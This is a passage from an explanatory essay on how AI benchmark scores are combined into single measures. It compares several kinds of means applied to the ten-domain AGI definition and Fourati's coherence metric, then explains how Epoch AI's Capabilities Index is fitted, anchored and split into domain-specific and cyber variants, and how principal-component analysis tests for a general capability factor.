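| 80, 50, 35 (weakest improved) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 49.1 |

The arithmetic mean rises by 5 points in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two gains. The harmonic mean rises by 0.9 points in one case and 12.7 in the other.

Another advantage of the geometric mean is that dividing every model's score in a domain by the same baseline never changes the ranking. P beats Q whether the report uses raw percentages (73.5 to 72.5) or percentages of the experts' scores (100 to 98.6). But neither the geometric nor the harmonic mean works with negative scores, so neither can average z-scores, which are negative for any model below the human average.

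### Ten domains and one AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from ten domains using an arithmetic mean with equal weights. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and each is worth 10 points, so a score of 100% means AGI. The paper scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

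| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing paragraphs | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and manipulating it | 2 | 4 |
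| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, GPT-5 scored 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 2 for theory of mind, 1 out of 1 for planning, 2 out of 4 for induction, and 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback.

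GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the size of the improvement depends on the weights. Someone who cared only about reasoning would see a rise from 0% to 70%, while someone who cared only about long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed would see no improvement.

The scores also depend on who grades the model. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and they expect people to assess models by hand with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date when a benchmark saturates, but two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

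Weighting the domains equally does not weight the underlying abilities equally. Vision has its own 10 points, but 4 of the 10 points for working memory also depend on it. It affects reasoning too. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were described in text instead of shown as images. Khoja is a co-author of the definition. If he and Hiscott are right that the remaining reasoning errors are mostly errors of perception, poor vision lowers a model's scores in at least three domains.

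The list of domains is also open to dispute. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of 16 broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, another co-author of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of the total weight to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half equally between quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. With this weighting, the nearest scores from the table (100%, 70%, 40% and 100%) and zero for sensorimotor ability would give GPT-5 39% instead of 57%.

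McGrew also lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5's total would have been 61%.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

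### The same scores under stricter means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the formula itself should penalise such a gap and that a warning is not enough. He says general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because people's abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, for example) and the weakest part of a complex engineered system often limits the whole.

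The argument from engineering seems stronger than the one from psychology. People who do well in one area tend to do well in others, but this correlation doesn't prove that a weakness in one ability holds back the rest, and it may not apply to AI. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics despite having no long-term memory storage.

Instead of choosing one mean, Fourati averages the generalised mean over every value of *p* from −1 to 1:

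$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". GPT-5 has a score of zero, which would make every mean with *p* ≤ 0 zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. The first two rows of the table are his results. The other two apply his formula to altered versions of GPT-5's profile.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | AUC |
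|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0% to 30% | 61% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-5 with speed raised from 30% to 60% | 61% | 17% | 0% | 25% |

GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% here because an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI* gave that total. Fourati's results are consistent with a working memory score of 50%, while the current version gives 40%. This difference hardly affects the other means.

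The third row is Fourati's own simulation, which he labels "GPT-6?" and plots as a curve. He concludes that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly increase overall coherence. In the fourth row, adding the same 30 points to speed raises the AUC by only about 1 point, which supports his conclusion.

However, much of the jump in the third row comes from the treatment of zeros. Raising memory storage from 0% to 1% would lift the AUC from 24% to 36%, about 40% of the gain from the whole repair. A 1% memory would be nearly as useless as none, so this part of the rise doesn't correspond to any real improvement.

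For the same reason, the 16% and the 24% both depend on the number that replaces zero. If Fourati had used 1% instead of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 39% and its AUC 36%. He says that one millionth is small enough not to affect the scores, but this is true only of the nine domain scores above zero. The domain scores are whole points out of 10, so we can't tell from them whether the zero domain's true value is closer to one millionth or to 1%.

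A single zero also keeps the AUC low, even if every other score is perfect. A system with 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but an AUC of 38%. This is the amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about, and readers may well find 38% a better description of it than 90%. But a system with 40% in all ten domains would have a higher AUC, 40%. Whether it should rank higher depends on what the system is for.

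Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 in its Pro version and 10% on the High setting, and its AUC of 24% is closer to those scores than its arithmetic mean is. GPT-4's AUC of 7% is close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because the comparison uses a different benchmark for each model, and a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard its designers made it. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, about twice the highest AUC possible for a model with no long-term memory storage.

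He also applies the method to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report on Gemini 3 Pro, and that model comes first with an AUC of 67%. It leads whichever mean is used, but the order of two other models changes. The scores he lists give OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5), but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3) and harmonic mean (10.8 to 16.8).

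Two benchmarks cause this reversal. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests understanding of computer screens, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%, a large gap that a user might notice. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, they scored 1.0% and 1.6%, a gap of only 0.6 points. But for both models, the MathArena result makes up over 60% of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean, so the strictest mean in the comparison depends mostly on a benchmark that both models almost completely failed.

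### Which mean fits which work

The right mean depends on how the abilities combine in the work. If the scores of 80, 50 and 20 are success rates, the arithmetic mean is right for a user with equal numbers of separate tasks in each domain. Even the arithmetic mean is too low for a user who can choose which tasks to give the model, because they can use it only in the first domain, where it succeeds 80% of the time, and do the rest themselves.

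If a job needs all three abilities in succession, with one attempt at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. The geometric mean, 43.1%, fits this case because three steps with that chance each would also give 8%. If the model can repeat each step until it succeeds, the three steps will take 1.25, 2 and 5 attempts on average. That is 8.25 attempts for three successes, a success rate of 36.4%, which is the harmonic mean.

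A strict mean therefore suits an employer who wants to hand over a whole job, while an arithmetic mean suits one who wants help with parts of it. Asking whether a system is an AGI is more like asking whether it can take over the whole job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues as requiring a system to match an educated adult across all domains, and concludes that the 2025 systems do not pass.

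A model's strengths can sometimes make up for its weaknesses within a single job too. Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving models a very large context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and they compensate for unreliable recall by connecting models to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If so, large context windows justify letting strong scores offset a weak memory score to some extent for short jobs, but very little for long ones.

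The choice of mean matters less near the top of the scale. Khoja and Hiscott forecast when a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95%, and Khoja puts the chance at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A model with that score can't be below 50% in any domain, because full marks in the rest wouldn't bring the total up to 95%. With 50% in one domain and full marks in the rest, the geometric mean would be 93% and the harmonic mean 91%.

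### When one domain is zero or badly measured

The main weakness of strict means is that a single bad measurement can reduce them to zero. Suppose a model succeeds at 80%, 50% and 5% of tasks in three domains, and is tested on 20 tasks in the weakest domain. It has a 36% chance of failing all 20. The geometric mean would then be zero instead of 27, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 45.0 to 43.3. A fault in the test harness could have the same effect. As long as one domain's score is zero, improvement in the others cannot raise the geometric mean.

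Strict means are also more sensitive to how a report divides its domains. Merging long-term storage and retrieval into one memory domain, as in McGrew's list, raises GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from zero to 54%. The geometric mean rises more because the merged domain's average of 20% replaces the zero for storage.

The same thing happens inside each domain. Fourati recalculates the domain scores with a weighted geometric mean of their parts, and GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%. The 2 points it lost on induction and the 1 point it lost on adaptation account for the whole drop, and adaptation accounts for most of it. He takes this as a sign that the original domain scores are inflated, but it could equally mean that the geometric mean gives too much influence to a 1-point test.

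Setting a minimum for each domain avoids some of these problems. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes levels of autonomy that a system reaches only if it passes a threshold in every family of tasks. He treats the list of scores as primary and any single number as optional. If the threshold were 40 in each domain, the model with 80, 50 and 20 would fail, and readers could see that it failed because of the third domain. Thresholds also don't let a high score offset a low one, and a bad measurement can still wrongly fail a system, but it leaves the other scores intact. However, a pass or fail result doesn't show progress below the threshold, such as a rise from 20 to 39.

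The arithmetic mean is probably the best default for a general report because readers understand it and it tolerates errors, provided the lowest domain score appears beside it. A geometric mean is worth adding when the work needs every ability and no score is close to zero. Fourati likewise recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside his measure, and says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

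An up-to-date comparison would need domain scores for newer models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. Both are now far behind the frontier, so neither 57% nor 24% describes current AI.

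## Indexes fitted to many benchmarks

All the averages above need a score for every model in every domain, but most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI lists results on three mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME) and FrontierMath (far harder problems). GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME, an average of 49%. The newer o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 77% on the mock AIME and 11% on FrontierMath, an average of 44%. GPT-4o mini has the higher average only because its two tests were easier. On the mock AIME, the only test both models took, o3-mini solved eleven times as many problems.

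Benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so giving every model the same tests would not help for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be hard for years now saturate in months. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. GSM8K was too easy to measure much of the difference between later models, and the mock AIME was too hard to separate models of GPT-4's generation. Any measure that covers several years therefore has to combine easy and hard tests.

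In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) "stitch" benchmarks together by jointly estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model on one scale. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Their data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method resembles item response theory, which is used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results appear.

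### The formula

The ECI rests on one equation, which predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score above 50% and a less capable one below it. The slope, $\alpha_b$, sets how fast the expected score rises with capability.

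Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
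| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the equation, because a rise from 20% to 80% always requires 2.77 divided by the slope. A benchmark tends to have a steep slope when its problems are about equally hard, since a model that can solve one of them can solve most of the others. A mixture of easy and hard problems gives a shallower slope.

A steep benchmark separates models near its difficulty better, but it stops being useful sooner. A model with an ECI of 162 should score about 97% on ARC-AGI and 79% on WeirdML. Another 5 ECI points would add about 2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 6 on WeirdML, so WeirdML would better distinguish models at that level.

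Inverting the equation gives the capability that a score implies. A score of 80% implies an ECI of 152 on ARC-AGI but 163 on WeirdML, although the two benchmarks have the same difficulty. Near the ends of the scale, the implied capability becomes very sensitive to small changes in the score. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 50.5% raises the implied ECI by 0.1 points, while going from 99% to 99.5% raises it by over 3. A single mislabelled puzzle could account for that half-point difference in score.

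### Stitching the benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues estimate the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together from the benchmark scores. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. GPT-4o mini did very well on GSM8K and badly on the mock AIME, so the mock AIME must be harder. o3-mini did well on the mock AIME and badly on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder still. With enough of these links, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues leave out models with three or fewer benchmark results, because such models contribute too few links.

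The links to the newest benchmarks are the weakest. If every model scores close to zero on a test, the test could be slightly too hard for them or far too hard, and we can't tell which from the scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Those estimates should improve once some models start to do well.

The fit doesn't need anyone to set weights for the domains, but weighting is still a problem. Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score because many benchmarks don't publish results question by question. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would therefore roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers were the same. An equally weighted average has the same weakness when a report splits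 one of its domains.

The choice of benchmarks therefore implicitly weights the index. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful work. They also took some scores from outside sources, which often tested different models with different software. A curated set of benchmarks would reduce these problems, but it would need enough overlap between models for the stitching to work.

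### The current version

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch keeps adding more, and its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven in July. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. It can only use those with scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes leaderboards based on Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head results.

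Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best value. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before looking at the data, and then uses the data to narrow them down. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range, so those estimates depend almost entirely on the benchmark scores. For slopes, the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes tend to differ, which helps most with benchmarks that have few results. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so it has no built-in trend that would make the ECI rise steadily over time.

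The new fit also treats some benchmarks as noisier than others. Each has its own noise level, $\sigma_b$, and for an expected score of $\mu$ the standard deviation of actual scores is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With a noise level of 0.1, actual scores typically differ from predicted scores by about 10 percentage points when the prediction is 50%, 6 points when it is 90%, and 2 points when it is 99%. The differences shrink because a score can't go above 100%.

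Epoch gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after normalisation. It also keeps a qualifying model's scores outside that range. The minimum makes sense because four scores of 99% would show only that the model was too capable for those benchmarks to measure.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof", which is true when individual benchmarks saturate. But if the best models scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark in the collection, the index could no longer place them on its scale, so Epoch has to keep finding harder tests.

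### Anchors

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between capability and difficulty enters the equation. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 would also leave the predictions unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units.

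Ho and colleagues fix their scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The gap of 0.84 between those two models equals 20 ECI points, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4's 1.60 converts to 125.0. Epoch's value for GPT-4 is 126.2, from a later fit with more data.

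The anchor models' scores have no uncertainty because Epoch AI rescales every plausible solution so that the two models score exactly 130 and 150. The interval for any other model shows the uncertainty in its score relative to these two. Epoch AI gives the following values in a table that extends into August 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
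| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
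| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The interval for GPT-5.1, which is very close to an anchor, is about 2 points wide, compared with 6 for Claude Fable 5 and 18 for LLaMA-7B. The other two intervals are wider partly because very weak and very strong models have fewer informative scores. But a model far from both anchors would have a wider interval even with as many informative scores, because any error in the distance between the anchors grows as the scale extends beyond them.

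When Epoch AI launched the index, its rough plan was to keep the same anchors as it added benchmarks, but it now says it may revisit them. New anchors could change every model's index value even if the models stayed the same.

Even with fixed anchors, values shift when Epoch refits the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0, and the later table gives 153.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted more, from 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it in an older table to a single value of 146.9 in the later one. New benchmarks, the new fitting method and a different way of combining a model's settings may all have contributed. At 14 points a year, the pace Epoch measures for the best models, the gap between 142.5 and 146.9 equals nearly four months of progress. A report should therefore take all its ECI values from the same edition and give the date.

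### What a point means

An ECI value means little by itself. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. If Epoch had anchored the scale by setting these two scores to 30 and 10, GPT-5 would seem three times as capable on the same evidence. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, but a score of 100 doesn't represent the average person, and the scale has no maximum. The published scale also has no human baseline, so an ECI of 162 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than an expert.

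Differences between values are meaningful. The scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the equation, the same gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (its expected score divided by its expected failure rate) by the same factor wherever the model starts. A five-point gain multiplies the odds by 2.9 on ARC-AGI and by 1.5 on WeirdML. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting score and is largest near 50%.

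Very small differences in ECI are best ignored. In Epoch's older table, GPT-5 scored higher at its high setting than at medium on both the mock AIME (91% vs. 87%) and FrontierMath (27% vs. 25%), but its ECI was slightly lower (149.6 vs. 150).

Readers who find ECI points too abstract can look up how models with a given ECI scored on familiar tests. GPT-4, at about 126, scored 1% on the mock AIME, and GPT-5, at 150, scored 87%. Ho and colleagues also suggest using the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, because many people have used both models. That step is about 24 points, so Claude Fable 5 is roughly half a step above GPT-5. But they admit that people's impressions of models are vague and that it is hard to imagine what a model two steps above the current best could do. Impressions also depend on speed and price, which the index leaves out.

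Another translation uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' own formula gives a similar answer:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

On their scale, a doubling corresponds to 0.19 units (ln 2 / 3.69), or about 4.5 ECI points. This gives a rough sense of size, but the relationship comes from models available in 2025, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will hold for later ones.

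### Specialised models and selective reporting

Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model from Alibaba, and Falcon-40B, a general model, both had an ECI of about 104 in Epoch's older table. The index would therefore not help someone choose between them for simple mathematics, even though the Qwen model scored 66% on GSM8K and Falcon scored 25%.

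Some of that gap may reflect training on similar problems rather than broader ability. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, which makes the ECI overestimate those models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) do this more, so the ECI may understate how far behind those models are.

Developers can also publish only their most flattering results. To counter this, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones. This reduces the bias, but a model whose scores come mostly from its developer could still have an ECI that is too high.

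Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. How much it misses is an empirical question. Epoch addresses specialisation by calculating separate values for some domains.

### One domain on the same scale

Epoch publishes a Math ECI and a software engineering ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the calculation, which has four steps.

1. Take the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general fit, and hold them fixed.
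2. Keep only the model's scores on benchmarks in the domain. The model needs at least two.
3. Find the capability that best predicts those scores.
4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The third step uses the older least-squares method. Apart from a small penalty on extreme values, it chooses the $C_m$ that minimises

$$\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{domain}}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}-\text{score}_{m,b}\right)^2$$

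Suppose a domain contained only WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and a model scored 60% on the first and 90% on the second. The WeirdML score alone would imply a capability of 150.5, and the ARC-AGI score alone 155.9. Ignoring the penalty and the final rescaling, the model's ECI for this domain would be about 153.9, the value that minimizes the sum of squares. At that value, the equation predicts 66% on WeirdML and 86% on ARC-AGI.

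For the 90% interval, Epoch repeats the calculation thousands of times. Each time it uses a plausible set of difficulties and slopes from the general fit, and a random sample of the model's scores in the domain, drawn with replacement. The example has only the minimum of two benchmarks, so half of these samples would contain just one of them. The interval would be wide, from about 150.5 to 155.9, even if Epoch knew the difficulties and slopes perfectly.

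A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Because the general ECI includes the mathematics results, the model's performance on other benchmarks must correspond to a value below 155. If mathematics had a third of the influence on the general ECI, for instance, the other benchmarks would correspond to about 152.5.

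The 5-point gap compares a model with the usual pattern among AI models. Neither a high nor a low Math ECI shows whether a model is better at mathematics than human mathematicians. The comparison also depends on the anchor models. Because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 130 and 150 in every domain, neither can have a strength or weakness on this measure. If GPT-5 were unusually good at mathematics, other models with a similar general ECI would look weak at it.

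### Why it can't show which domain is moving faster

Epoch states that domain-specific ECIs can't be used to compare long-term progress between domains, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

In an invented example, the general ECI of the best models rises by 10 points over a year, while their scores rise from 20% to 80% on a mathematics test and from 33% to 67% on a coding test. The general fit accounts for the difference by giving the mathematics test a slope of about 0.28 and the coding test about 0.14. When Epoch then holds those slopes fixed and refits capability, the gains of 60 percentage points in mathematics and 34 in coding both become 10 ECI points.

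The slope for mathematics may be steep because mathematical ability grew faster in that year, or because the problems were closer together in difficulty, so that models passed most of them at about the same time. Readers can't tell which from the index alone. Comparing the pace of progress in two domains requires information beyond the models' own scores, such as a human baseline in each domain.

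A domain-specific ECI can show a change in one model's position relative to others. If one developer's models go from 4 points below their general ECI in mathematics to 4 points above it, the common scaling can't explain the change, because it applies to every developer's models. Epoch says a one-off jump in capability should also be visible.

### The Cyber ECI

The general collection already includes mathematics and software engineering benchmarks. It has almost none for cybersecurity, so Epoch had no difficulties and slopes to hold fixed. Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fitted them jointly with the general ones, using the older least-squares approach. Results from models tested on both kinds of benchmark link the new ones to the common scale. Epoch then follows the usual steps for a domain.

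Epoch fits the Cyber ECI separately, while the general ECI displayed beside it still comes from the Bayesian fit, so a small gap between the two values may come from the difference in methods rather than from the model. The separate fit also means that the Cyber ECI can lag behind updates to the general index. Some models, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so readers can't tell from these figures whether cybersecurity is a relative strength for them.

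An earlier version, from June 2026, shows how many decisions go into such a collection. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests from governments, companies and researchers. These included exercises from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Epoch entered the exercises' four difficulty levels as four benchmarks, which added useful information about a wide range of abilities but probably also gave the exercises more influence on the fit than they would have had as one benchmark.

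Epoch also had to correct for tasks that no model could complete. ExploitGym contains 898 real software vulnerabilities, and models must use each one to run their own code on the target. Its creators estimated that this was possible for only 60 to 70% of them. The ECI equation assumes that a sufficiently capable model will approach 100%, so without a correction it would underrate even a model that completed every possible task. Epoch therefore treated 65%, or about 584 vulnerabilities, as a full score, so a model that succeeded with 292 would score 50% instead of 32.5%. Epoch reports that the exact ceiling made little difference to its results, as long as it was at least 50%.

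This cyber version of the index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, but it covered only part of cybersecurity. Most of its benchmarks tested whether a model could exploit a known weakness, and only one focused on defence. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so it relied on other evidence for that skill, such as companies' reports of vulnerabilities they had found. It was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in that skill.

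## Testing whether one number describes the models

The ECI equation gives each model only one capability value, so fitting it would produce a single number per model even if abilities in mathematics, coding and vision were unrelated. To check whether one number describes the models fairly, researchers examine how scores on different benchmarks correlate across models.

### The procedure

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, using the models that took both. A correlation of 1 means that the two benchmarks agree perfectly on how the models compare, and 0 means that they are unrelated.
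2. Extract the principal components, which are weighted sums of the benchmark scores. The first component has the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
3. Compare the size of each component with what random data would produce.
4. Look at which benchmarks and models the first component describes badly.

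Suppose there are two mathematics benchmarks and two vision benchmarks, and the correlation within each domain is 0.8. The table shows how much of the variation each component captures when the domains are closely or loosely related.

| Correlation between domains | First component | Second component | Third and fourth, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 35% | 5% |

In both rows, the first component is the average of the four scores, and the second is the difference between mathematics and vision. In the bottom row, that difference accounts for over a third of the variation, and a report that gave only the average would omit it.

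The comparison with random data is necessary because unrelated benchmarks partly agree by chance, especially when there are few models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to remove any real relationship between the benchmarks. With seven models and five benchmarks, the first component captured more than 58% of the variation in one shuffle out of twenty. With 19 models, this threshold fell to 41%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, which gave a threshold of 15%.

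The same comparison is a poor test of the second component. The shares of all the components add up to 100%, so a large first component leaves little for the rest. In Krakauer's main analysis the first component takes 90%, so the second can't exceed 10%, but the threshold from the shuffled data is about 30%. No second component could have passed, and the same is true of six of his seven analyses. In Zhu's data, the second component would have needed nearly two thirds of what the first left over to pass. Finding that only one component beats random data is good evidence for a general factor but poor evidence that there are no other factors. A fairer test would compare the second component with simulated data that already contain one general factor.

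### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found an average rank correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. One passage on Epoch's web page swaps these two figures, almost certainly by mistake, since the page's summary and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* both give the higher figure for benchmarks in the same category.

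Models that are good at mathematics therefore tend to be good at coding too. But a correlation of 0.68 leaves 54% of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other (1 − 0.68²), and some of that is noise. Epoch required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, and with five models, the rankings from two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

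The ECI's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90. This is weak support for the index, since those benchmarks are its inputs. The range, from 0.46 to 0.96, is more informative because it shows that the index describes some benchmarks much worse than others.

### What the components look like

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham extracted principal components from the scores behind an earlier version of the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it resembles an average.

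It was borderline whether the second component stood out from random data. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" and thinks it matches Anthropic's focus on agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps). All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

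Many of the scores in this analysis are estimates. Burnham filled each gap in the table using the five models with the most similar results, which probably makes the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

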